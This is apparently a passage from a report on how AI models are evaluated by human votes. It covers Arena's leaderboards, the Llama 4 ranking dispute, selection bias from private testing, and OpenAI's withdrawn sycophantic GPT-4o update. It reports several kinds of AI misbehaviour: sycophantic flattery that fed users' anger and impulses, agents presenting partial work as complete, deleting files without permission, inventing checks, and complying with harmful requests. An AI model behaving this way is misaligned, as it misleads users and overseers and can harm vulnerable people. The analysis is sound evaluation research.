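GPT-4.1 did about as well when it read both answers and chose the one it judged better. Leaving out ties, it agreed with the user in 68% of cases. It chose the answer the user had voted against 1,102 times, more often than the fact count did, because it rarely called a tie. In a separate check by Miroyan and colleagues, three human experts also agreed with users 68% of the time on a sample of 100 contests, again leaving out ties.

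These figures come from different sets of contests, and the fact count had an advantage because it skipped close calls. Still, each of the three methods disagreed with the user in nearly a third of the contests where both chose a winner. Some of that disagreement must be careless voting, but some of it reflects things only the user knew. For example, one user typed only "Potatoes". One answer covered the history and nutritional value of potatoes, and the other covered varieties and cooking. The first scored higher on facts, but the user preferred the second, perhaps because they were planning dinner. A list of facts could not have shown which answer the user wanted, which supports the argument that the person who asked is the best judge.

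The fact count also has a serious limitation as a check on accuracy. When Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues drew up the lists from the two answers alone, without any web pages, agreement with users barely changed. The method can evidently match users' votes without independent evidence that the facts are true. A plausible invention in an answer could therefore get onto the list and earn that answer a point. Longer answers also have room for more facts, so the agreement with votes doesn't show whether people were rewarding information or length.

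### Do length and citations reflect quality?

Users may have good reason to prefer long answers with many citations. A longer answer can cover more of the question, and a model that reads more sources may give a better answer and also cite more of them. The votes offer some support for this view, because length mattered less than half as much for factual lookups, where extra text is least useful. Users therefore don't seem to reward padding on every kind of question.

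Miroyan and colleagues also compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without search in the ordinary Chatbot Arena, where people don't expect answers from the web. They hid the citations so that these could not influence the votes. Over 544 contests, users preferred the version without search 156 times and the version with search 143 times, and called 245 ties. For factual lookups, however, they significantly preferred the version with search, probably because it gave better information. For tasks such as summarising or translating a text, there were weak signs that search made the answers worse.

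The researchers then did the reverse and entered Gemini without search in Search Arena. It lost 126 contests to models with search, won 90 and tied 99. This also suggests that search helps, but less clearly, because the opponents were different models and had citations that users could see. Still, Gemini won 42% of the contests with a winner, on a site where people go to search the web. Gemini 2.5 Pro was stronger than many of its opponents and may have been able to answer some questions without searching. But users with no other source could also have mistaken an outdated answer for a current one.

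The voting data alone can't separate these explanations. The formula gives each model its own strength score, so the coefficient for length doesn't just reflect some good models writing longer answers. But the same model may write a longer answer when its search has gone well, and users may then vote for the better information. Researchers could isolate the effect of length only by adding text with no new information to some answers at random and seeing whether those answers won more votes. The trust experiment ran a similar test for links and found a small effect.

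The quality argument is weakest for irrelevant citations. They may appear in answers that are good for other reasons, but they do not help anyone check a claim. Even if users are indifferent to them, a reward model trained on votes like these could score answers with irrelevant citations more highly, because it would learn whatever goes with winning. A search engine trained with that reward model would then learn to produce more irrelevant citations. A statistical correction for length and number of citations wouldn't solve this, because it doesn't check whether the cited pages support the text. Miroyan and colleagues suggest combining votes with separate measures of accuracy and of how well citations match the claims.

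### The leaderboard in 2026

Search Arena has grown quickly since its first release. On 26 March 2026, Arena (2026) listed 335,858 votes on 23 models, more than twice as many votes as in mid-January. Its operator reached $100 million in annualised revenue from its paid evaluation service by June, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

An Anthropic model led the March table with a score of 1254, plus or minus 6 points. The next seven models, from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, scored between 1207 and 1219. Arena gave all seven the same range of possible ranks, second to eighth.

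Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the top model's 35-point lead over second place means it would win about 55% of their matchups, excluding ties. The second-place model would win just under 52% of its matchups against the eighth-place model. A company choosing among the models ranked second through eighth would have good reason to ignore the ranking and choose based on price, speed or its own tests.

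The order also changes fast. In mid-January, a Google model narrowly led Arena's table, but two OpenAI models were too close to separate from it. By late February, an Anthropic model had a clear lead. Perplexity shared first place in the spring of 2025, but its best model was 15th in Arena's February table and, by the formula, would have only about a 34% chance of beating the leader. Companies have released stronger models since March, so that month's table is a poor guide to who leads in late 2026.

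## Chatbot Arena and Llama 4: how a public leaderboard can mislead

Arena became known for Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that works like Search Arena but covers all kinds of prompts. AI companies often advertise a high score when they release a model. In April 2025 Meta advertised a score for Llama 4 that came from a different version than the one people could download.

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April. Meta said in its announcement, which Willison quoted, that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on the leaderboard. That version reached second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. In response to questions from users, the platform, then called LMArena, also added the downloadable version. The downloadable version ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard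 tests* (2025).

Meta had mentioned the experimental version, so a careful reader could have noticed that it was different, but not how it differed. In a statement quoted by Willison, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference." LMArena publicly released more than 2,000 head-to-head results and said it would update its rules. *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming* reports that Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel said the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and described this one as optimised for chat.

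The drop of 30 places probably makes the released model look worse than it was. The Decoder pointed out that many models' scores were very close, and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Still, a company that chose Maverick because it ranked second would have got a model that voters liked much less. The votes for the experimental version may all have been genuine, but Meta was wrong to use them to advertise a different model.

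### Private tests before release

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Llama 4 was an extreme case of a common practice. They combined data on two million votes, 243 models and 42 providers from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They began investigating after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than its rivals.

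Companies could enter unreleased models in Chatbot Arena under false names and compare their scores before deciding which one to release. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues found 27 unreleased models from Meta and 10 from Google. All of Meta's appeared in the weeks before Llama 4 came out. Another 16 Meta models were on a separate leaderboard for models that can read images. The researchers found no unreleased models from universities and concluded that only some developers knew they could test models this way.

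They also pointed to how quickly the top-ranked model changed. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and a different Google model took the lead the next day. Google is unlikely to have developed its second model in a week, so it was probably testing several at once.

### Why the best of several equal models looks too strong

Private testing can distort the leaderboard even if every vote is honest. Suppose a company enters ten variants, each with a true score of 1200 and a measured score with a standard error of 10 points. For a model that wins about half its contests, the standard error is roughly 347/√n points, where n is the number of votes excluding ties, so a 10-point error corresponds to about 1,200 votes.

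By chance, some variants will score around 1190 and others around 1210. The highest of ten random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the luckiest variant will score about 1215. If the company releases that one and the other nine scores stay private, its model appears about 15 points stronger than it is. The overstatement grows with the number of variants, but more and more slowly:

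| Equal variants tested | Average overstatement with a 10-point error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 5 | 12 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

A model with a 15-point lead over another would win only about 52% of votes between them, but that lead can move it up several places where scores are close. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Cohere's model Aya-Vision-8B without telling the platform they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. A company that can enter the same model twice and keep the better score can therefore move up the table without improving the model.

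In practice the variants differ, so choosing the highest score may also pick out a better model. Suppose the ten variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the measurement error is still 10 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or 14.1 points. On average, the highest is 22 points above the mean, with 11 points from a real advantage with voters and 11 from luck. The company can't tell how much of its own result is luck until it collects new votes.

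Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better than the other on different benchmarks. They scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. By the formula above, that gap is harder to explain by chance, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring version.

The researchers' simulation of private testing is less convincing because they give two different results for it. In one passage, testing ten variants adds about 100 points, and in another, testing 20 adds about 50. The gain depends on how much the variants' measured scores vary. A 50-point gain from 20 variants would require a standard deviation of about 27 points, and a 100-point gain from ten would require about 65. The 38-point gap between the two Aya versions makes 27 plausible, but one pair of models is weak evidence.

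### What Arena disputed about private testing

Arena published a reply accepting some of the recommendations and disputing many of the claims. It objected that Singh and colleagues had chosen the variation in their simulation arbitrarily, so the 100-point gain had nothing to do with the real leaderboard. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrived. That is reasonable for models of equal quality. With 3,000 votes each, the error is about 6 points, so the best of 50 such models would score about 14 points too high.

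New votes reduce the effect. If the score counts all votes equally, the part due to luck halves once the model has received as many votes after the selection as before it, and falls to a tenth once it has received nine times as many. But a company can announce the model's rank on release day, when the overstatement is greatest and the press is paying most attention.

Arena also said that the two identical Aya copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so their scores were consistent with equal quality. That is correct, but it doesn't answer Singh and colleagues' objection, because if the scores differ only by chance, a company that keeps only the higher one benefits from that chance.

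On unequal access, Arena said it had published its testing policy in March 2024 and that any developer could test as many models as the site had room for. Larger companies entered more models because they built more. Cohere itself had tested nine models since January 2025, including those that read images. Arena said this was two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. These figures weaken the claim of favouritism, but they don't show whether small laboratories knew they could test several versions at once. Arena promised to state explicitly in its policy that developers can do this.

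Arena also argued that a large gain can come only from a better model, and that helping companies find their best model is good. This is true if "best" means the model that visitors to the site prefer. A company that wants the variant with the most accurate answers may choose the wrong one if it relies on rank.

The main disagreement is about the unpublished scores. Arena said it designed its policy to stop companies from just reporting their highest test score, because it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Willison was disappointed by this answer, since a company that sees the unpublished scores first can release whichever model did best. The rule also failed with Llama 4, when the leaderboard showed a different model from the one Meta had released.

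Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every private score permanently and to limit each company to, for example, three variants at a time. Arena instead promised to label a score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 votes after release, but only if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel. A company that tested exactly ten equally strong variants, with 2,000 votes each, would still gain about 12 points on average without getting the label. Outsiders can't calculate how much any particular company gained unless the private scores are published.

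### Votes and prompts as training data

A company can also record the visitors' prompts that Chatbot Arena sends to its own servers and later use them in training. Developers whose models run on someone else's servers often have to rely on public data or request a fifth of the data from contests involving their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the leaderboard's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received a combined 29.7%.

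Each private variant a company tests increases its share of the prompts collected on the platform. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. The platform also showed some models far more often than others. On some days, a single Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of contests, while the highest figure for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%.

Singh and colleagues also found that Arena had, without notice, almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. They argue that this too makes the scores less reliable, because the Bradley-Terry model assumes that each model's contests are a fair sample and that shared opponents connect all the models.

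Arena replied that it deliberately shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that the largest companies tend to have several of them. It promised to mark retired models clearly. It also disputed a figure of 8.8% for open models, saying the correct share was 40.9%. The gap seems to come mostly from the definition of "open". Singh and colleagues give 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for those whose developers release only the weights, a total of 38.6%.

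To find out how useful Chatbot Arena data are, Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of examples, keeping the total amount of training the same. With no Chatbot Arena data, the model won 23.5% of its comparisons on Arena-Hard, which uses a language model as the judge. When 70% of the examples came from Chatbot Arena, it won 49.9%. It improved much less on other tasks.

Arena objected that Arena-Hard is a static benchmark of 500 prompts with no human votes, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much on the live leaderboard. The objection is fair. Singh and colleagues report a 98.6% correlation between the benchmark and the leaderboard, but a high correlation across existing models doesn't guarantee that training for Arena-Hard will raise a model's leaderboard score by a similar amount.

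In October 2026, more than a year later, Arena reported a result much closer to the evidence it had said was missing. It had trained image models on five million of its own votes, combined with scores for explicit criteria. The training raised one of them, FLUX.2-dev, to second place on Arena's live leaderboard for generated images. Image models may respond differently from chatbots, and the explicit criteria may have contributed much of the gain. But this leaderboard is based on human votes, and a company with access to millions of them can evidently use them to climb it.

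### Correcting for length and formatting

Even without private tests or extra data, a company can gain votes by making its answers look better. In *Does Style Matter?* (2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, who worked on Chatbot Arena, tried to separate an answer's appearance from its content. They added differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages to the Bradley-Terry formula, much as Miroyan and colleagues later did with citations on Search Arena. The corrected score estimates how often a model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

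Length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first. A company choosing between a small, cheap model and a larger one could have decided differently depending on which table it read.

The correction adjusts only for the features it measures, so a model that flatters its users or agrees with them too readily keeps any votes it gains that way. The correction can also go too far, since a numbered list may be the clearest way to give instructions. In July 2026, Arena added a ranking based on both votes and factual accuracy.

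### Planted votes and close rankings

Hiding the models' names protects the vote only if voters can't tell which model wrote an answer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), co-written by members of the Chatbot Arena team, showed that someone trying to promote a model could recognise its answers with more than 95% accuracy and vote for it each time. In an offline simulation of a site without defences, roughly a thousand planted votes were enough to change the ranking. The researchers worked with Chatbot Arena to add defences.

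A few planted votes matter most when scores are close or a model is new. If a model has won 1,500 of 3,000 contests, 100 planted wins would raise its win rate from 50% to 51.6% and its rating by about 11 points. If it had won half of 30,000 contests, the same 100 votes would raise its rating by only about one point.

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing as few as two specific votes from one set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes would change the top-ranked model. The leader and the runner-up were both versions of GPT-4.

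That number is less alarming than it sounds, because the researchers searched for the two most influential votes. Removing two at random would almost never have the same effect. The top models were also practically tied, which a confidence interval would have shown. On MT-bench, a smaller test with carefully written questions and expert judges, the researchers had to remove 83 of 2,575 judgments to change the leader.

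### Who votes

As on Search Arena, the voters are volunteers, and nobody checks whether they resemble a particular product's users. An alternative is to recruit a sample. Prolific, a company that finds paid participants for researchers, did this for HUMAINE, a study and leaderboard it published in 2025. It recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain from 22 demographic groups, had them talk to and compare 28 models, and weighted the results to match census data.

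Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with an estimated 95.6% probability of being the best model by this measure. It had also ranked above Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena that April, so its win with a more representative sample was not surprising. But opinions differed most between age groups, and some models' ranks changed considerably with participants' age. An average dominated by younger people could mislead a company whose users are mostly older.

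HUMAINE also asked about separate qualities. Participants called a tie in 10% of comparisons when choosing an overall winner, but in 65% when judging trust, ethics and safety. A short conversation about an ordinary subject may give people little evidence of whether a model is safe. A high overall rank therefore doesn't mean that people found the model trustworthy, or that they could tell whether it was.

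Prolific sells access to samples like this one, so it benefits if AI companies come to distrust volunteers. That doesn't justify dismissing the age differences. But recruited participants take part because Prolific pays them, whereas at least some visitors to Chatbot Arena have a question they want answered, so a more representative group may write less representative prompts. A company with enough users of its own could avoid this tradeoff by testing on them.

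### Arena as a business

The platform began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became a company in April 2025, according to Wikiwand's *Arena (AI platform)*. That September, LMArena began selling evaluations based on human feedback to AI developers and other businesses. It renamed itself Arena in January 2026. It was valued at $1.7 billion that month, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026), and at $3.1 billion in October, when it announced another $200 million in funding.

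Arena therefore earns money from companies whose models it ranks. Singh and colleagues did not show that anyone could buy a higher score. But they recommended that Arena publish the results of all its private tests, and a paying customer would probably object to that, which gives Arena a reason to keep the results private.

### Scoring agents on what they do

Arena has also moved beyond votes between two answers. In its Agent Mode, visitors give an AI agent a job, such as writing software or researching a subject, and the agent can search the web, run commands and create files. As Arena (2026) explains, it randomly chooses the model for each session and compares the outcomes:

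effect of a model = average outcome in its sessions − average outcome if every model were equally likely

This is close to an A/B test with dozens of versions. Arena initially used five signals. Three were whether the user approved of the final result, whether praise outnumbered complaints, and whether the agent successfully followed corrections. The other two, which don't depend on the user's opinion, were how quickly the agent recovered from a failed command and whether it tried to use a tool that didn't exist.

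The first three still do. Arena found that agents sometimes presented partly finished jobs as complete, which it calls "bluffing". If the user believed the agent, they would approve the result, and the session would count as a success.

The choice of signals can also change the order. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) covered 69 models and 1,064,228 sessions on 22 November. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 1,487 points, 107 ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. On task completion alone, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 1,346, practically level with Fable 5.2 at 1,338. The median task cost $33.11 with Fable 5.2 and $8.38 with Sonnet 5.5, each at its highest setting. A team that mainly wanted its tasks finished could get about the same result for about a quarter of the price, but couldn't tell this from the overall index.

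In October, Arena introduced an Alignment Index, which measures how well agents do what people intend, based on 27 models and 90,000 real sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the best. Even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have made checks they hadn't made. Users would probably notice a missing file eventually, but they could easily approve a result because of an invented check.

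Arena tested models on dangerous requests separately, without live users. According to 凤凰网's *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026), a Chinese news report, Arena took 735 requests that a model should refuse from 180,000 real conversations, involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. It ran each request five times on 15 models with downloadable weights, in an environment cut off from the internet, and had other models grade the results. It has not yet tested closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini in this way.

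On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs, ranging from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Over five attempts at each request, MiniMax's model complied at least once for 68.3% of the requests. If every attempt had carried the same independent 44.2% risk, that figure would have been about 95%, so the model must have refused some kinds of request much more reliably than others. In 29.5% of cases, a model took some action before refusing, so someone who judged only its final reply would have seen a refusal.

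## ChatGPT in April 2025: users liked an update that was withdrawn

A company with enough users can compare versions of a model on its own customers instead of Arena's volunteers. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The users in the A/B test liked the new version. OpenAI released it to everyone but withdrew it days later because it was sycophantic, meaning it told users what pleased them at the expense of truth or their interests.

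Most of what outsiders know about the decision comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached all users on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation) to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April, which took about a day.

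After the update, ChatGPT flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be dangerous for people who had mental health problems or had come to depend on the chatbot.

### The checks before release

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o during the model's first year in ChatGPT. For each update, the company tested many small training changes separately, combined them into a single model and ran four kinds of checks on it.

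| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks | How the model came across in conversation | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| Safety tests | Help for malicious users, and answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No problem reported |
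| Small A/B tests | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Users seemed to like it |

In the spot checks, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", experienced staff who design the model's behaviour talk with the new model to catch problems that automated tests and A/B tests might miss. The safety tests could block a release, but they mainly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for made-up information and deception, mostly to track progress.

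None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* points out that the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, already included the instruction "don't be sycophantic". OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work had not become part of the release process.

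### How the training changed

Like RedNote, OpenAI rewards a model for answers that score well in the last stage of training. The score combines several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

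OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, although each change had looked beneficial in its own test. In an invented example, the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.6 and 0.9. One change gives the thumbs signal 30% of the total weight. Another accidentally makes the primary signal more lenient, raising its score for the flattering answer to 0.7. The honest answer still scores higher after either change alone, but with both changes the flattering answer wins by 0.76 to 0.74.

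| Reward in the invented example | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Thumbs signal added | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Primary signal more lenient | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Both changes | 0.74 | 0.76 |

Training favours the flattering answer over the honest one only when both changes are made. A company can therefore approve each change separately and still get a bad model, unless it also tests the combination for flattery.

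A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, since people may press it because the answer was correct or because it complimented them. Former OpenAI researcher Ryan Lowe, quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

Lowe took the April update to be the first to use thumbs ratings as a reward, and Simon Willison, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was surprised that OpenAI had waited so long. OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, makes Lowe's reading less certain because it describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of how the company teaches its models. OpenAI may therefore have used them before in some other way.

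OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment", and that caution seems right. The explanation fits what happened, but the published account doesn't describe the obvious test of retraining the model without the thumbs signal to see whether the sycophancy disappears. OpenAI also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

### Why OpenAI released it anyway

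Before its release, the update did well in offline tests and an A/B test, but a few testers had misgivings. OpenAI released it because users had responded well, and a week later said this was "the wrong call".

The decision is easier to criticise in hindsight. The testers who had doubts were mostly worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, points out that it can be very hard to work out what is off about a model, and that relying on such judgments feels risky. OpenAI also hasn't said how often its testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine. If they often had, their unease in April would have been weak evidence. Willison still thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B tests over its testers.

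The positive evidence was also weaker than it looked, because OpenAI used thumbs ratings both to train the new model and as one of the measures in its A/B test. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups will tend to do well on that measure, whether its answers have become better or just more flattering. RedNote had a similar problem when it scored its model offline with the reward system it had used in training. OpenAI's problem affected the live test, which a company would normally rely on to catch such a mistake. Side-by-side preferences and usage were separate measures, but flattery can raise those too if users enjoy it.

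The offline evaluations and the A/B test failed in different ways. The offline evaluations didn't cover sycophancy, so their good scores were not evidence for or against it. The A/B test detected the change in behaviour but scored at least some of it as an improvement. A benchmark for sycophancy might have helped, and so might having somebody read a sample of the answers in the A/B test. More mathematics questions or more A/B test users would not have helped.

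Live use eventually exposed the problem through complaints, and OpenAI concluded that real use helps it spot subtle changes in tone. But the complaints came after the full release, and a small test should catch such a problem before everyone has the model.

### What the New York Times added

Seven months later, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) described the A/B test in more detail in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

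OpenAI narrowed many candidate updates down to a handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety, then gave these to some of its users. A version known internally as HH stood out. Four employees said users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily. By then, the share of people returning each day or week had become an important measure for the product team.

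A team called Model Behavior, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, did the spot check. A member of the team said that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users in over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. This makes the testers' concerns look somewhat more specific than OpenAI suggested, though both accounts could be true if the discussion in the channel never became a formal objection.

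The article is also more definite about the cause. OpenAI's teams concluded that their training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

After the release, ChatGPT's most vocal users hated HH. One of them mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. There are several possible reasons why this reaction differed from the A/B test. People who complain in public may not resemble the average user. Compliments may also become irritating with repetition, and OpenAI first blamed the failure on too much focus on short-term feedback. Finally, people in a small test see only their own conversations, but after a full release they can compare screenshots, and someone who learns that ChatGPT calls everyone a genius will value the compliment less.

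OpenAI described the version it restored as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, a late March update known as GG, was also sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose the update's gains in mathematics, science and coding. At the time, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying" and blamed more than one recent update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't mention any objection to GG from Model Behavior, so the spot checks may have missed its sycophancy.

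The most serious harm would have been hard to see in any small test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases don't show how many of the crises ChatGPT caused, and HH was available for only a few days. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some of them would surely have had these signs without a chatbot. An A/B test with 10,000 people in each group would include about seven such users per group. OpenAI would need about 150,000 people in each group to reliably detect a rise from 0.07% to 0.10%. It would also have to look for the signs, and at the time of the April update it was not yet searching conversations for psychological distress.

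High usage could even be a bad sign. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month, and the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or distressed people may use it more, so this doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes. But a company that treats more daily visits as a sign of benefit would conclude that these people benefited most.

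### Experiments on flattering answers

OpenAI never published the numbers from its A/B test, but controlled experiments have tested whether people prefer answers that take their side. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments with 1,604 people. The 2026 version in *Science* added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants, all based in the United States.

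In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In all four, forum users had decided that the poster was. Participants then read a reply that either approved of what they had done or agreed with that judgment. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Cheng and colleagues set up one version of the chatbot to take the user's side about as often as leading commercial models do, and another to disapprove.

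All participants then answered questions on a seven-point scale. The table shows how much higher or lower the average answer was among people who got the sycophantic version.

| Question | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was I in the right? | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Would I apologise or try to repair things? | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
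| How good was the response? | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would I come back with similar questions? | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People rated the sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher for quality and trusted the source more. But they also became more certain that they were right and less willing to reconcile. In the imagined disputes, 75% of participants who had read the disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault in a message to the other person, compared with 50% of those who had read the approving one.

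One explanation is that the sycophantic answers were much less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. Participants often called these answers "objective" or "fair", so they did not see them as flattery. A friendly tone did not significantly change how right people felt or how willing they were to apologise, so making a chatbot sound less gushing would not necessarily fix the problem alone.

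In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that it came from an AI. Those told it came from an AI rated it lower but were influenced just as much. People may therefore follow bad advice even when they give it a low rating for trust.

The experiments compare approval only with disapproval. When the researchers tried neutral replies, people often read them as approval, so the results don't show how much people prefer flattery to a balanced answer, which is closer to the choice OpenAI faced. In the live chat, the researchers also knew only one side of the story, so a participant who felt less need to apologise may have had good reason. Right after a single conversation, participants said they would return, whereas OpenAI could observe whether people did.

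Even so, the results suggest that A/B tests could measure this kind of harm. By the sample-size formula in the Bing section, the published confidence intervals imply that about 150 people per group would be enough to detect the difference in rated quality in the live chat, and about 240 per group would be enough to detect the difference in willingness to repair the relationship. To measure the second difference, a company would have to ask users about that willingness.

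Other companies' models had the same problem. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models from several companies 2,000 posts in which a Reddit forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. They also approved of harmful or dishonest plans, such as forging a supervisor's signature, 47% of the time. Better models have not automatically solved the problem. Губайловский's Russian news article *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* describes a Stanford study of known weaknesses in language models. Nearly half disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but three got worse, including the tendency to agree with users.

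### What OpenAI promised, and what it measures now

In its May 2025 account, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before release. It also promised to block a launch over problems with behaviour such as personality, deception or made-up information, even if the A/B test looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a tester's judgment. It planned to let volunteers try some models early and to give more weight to spot checks. In its first account, it had promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

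OpenAI had promised to measure sycophancy, and its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports that the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of prompts, the average score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main version of GPT-5, a drop of 64%. In early A/B tests, sycophancy in a random sample of answers fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

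This A/B test addressed the gap from April because OpenAI examined the answers instead of relying on users' approval. The offline and live results also roughly agreed. But both depend on OpenAI's definition of sycophancy, and a model trained against a score may learn to avoid only what the score detects. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the system card, accepts that less obvious flattery is a large short-term improvement but warns that flattery people don't notice could be more dangerous.

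An overall average can also hide problems with particular subjects. In 2026 Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. According to the passage Willison quotes, Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found GPT-5 colder and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that included a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A company under that pressure may go back to choosing updates that raise retention in A/B tests. Meta's AI characters are a more direct example of this risk.

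OpenAI has since added sets of test conversations for related harms, including one on emotional reliance. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes work during the same period with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. That work reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%.

By August 2026, OpenAI was also using simulated users to hold long, difficult conversations with the model, as its *GPT-5.6* (2026) explains. These conversations can reveal problems that don't show up in a single answer. OpenAI had also built an offline test from past conversations in which users had reported factual errors. This is safer than rewarding whatever people liked, because OpenAI uses the complaints only to choose the questions, and a separate model with web access checks the new answers for errors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published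 in October, lists both kinds of test, along with a new mental health benchmark.

The August document has no separate section on sycophancy. OpenAI may still measure it as part of other tests or without publishing the results, but outsiders can't use that document to track changes from the GPT-5 figures.

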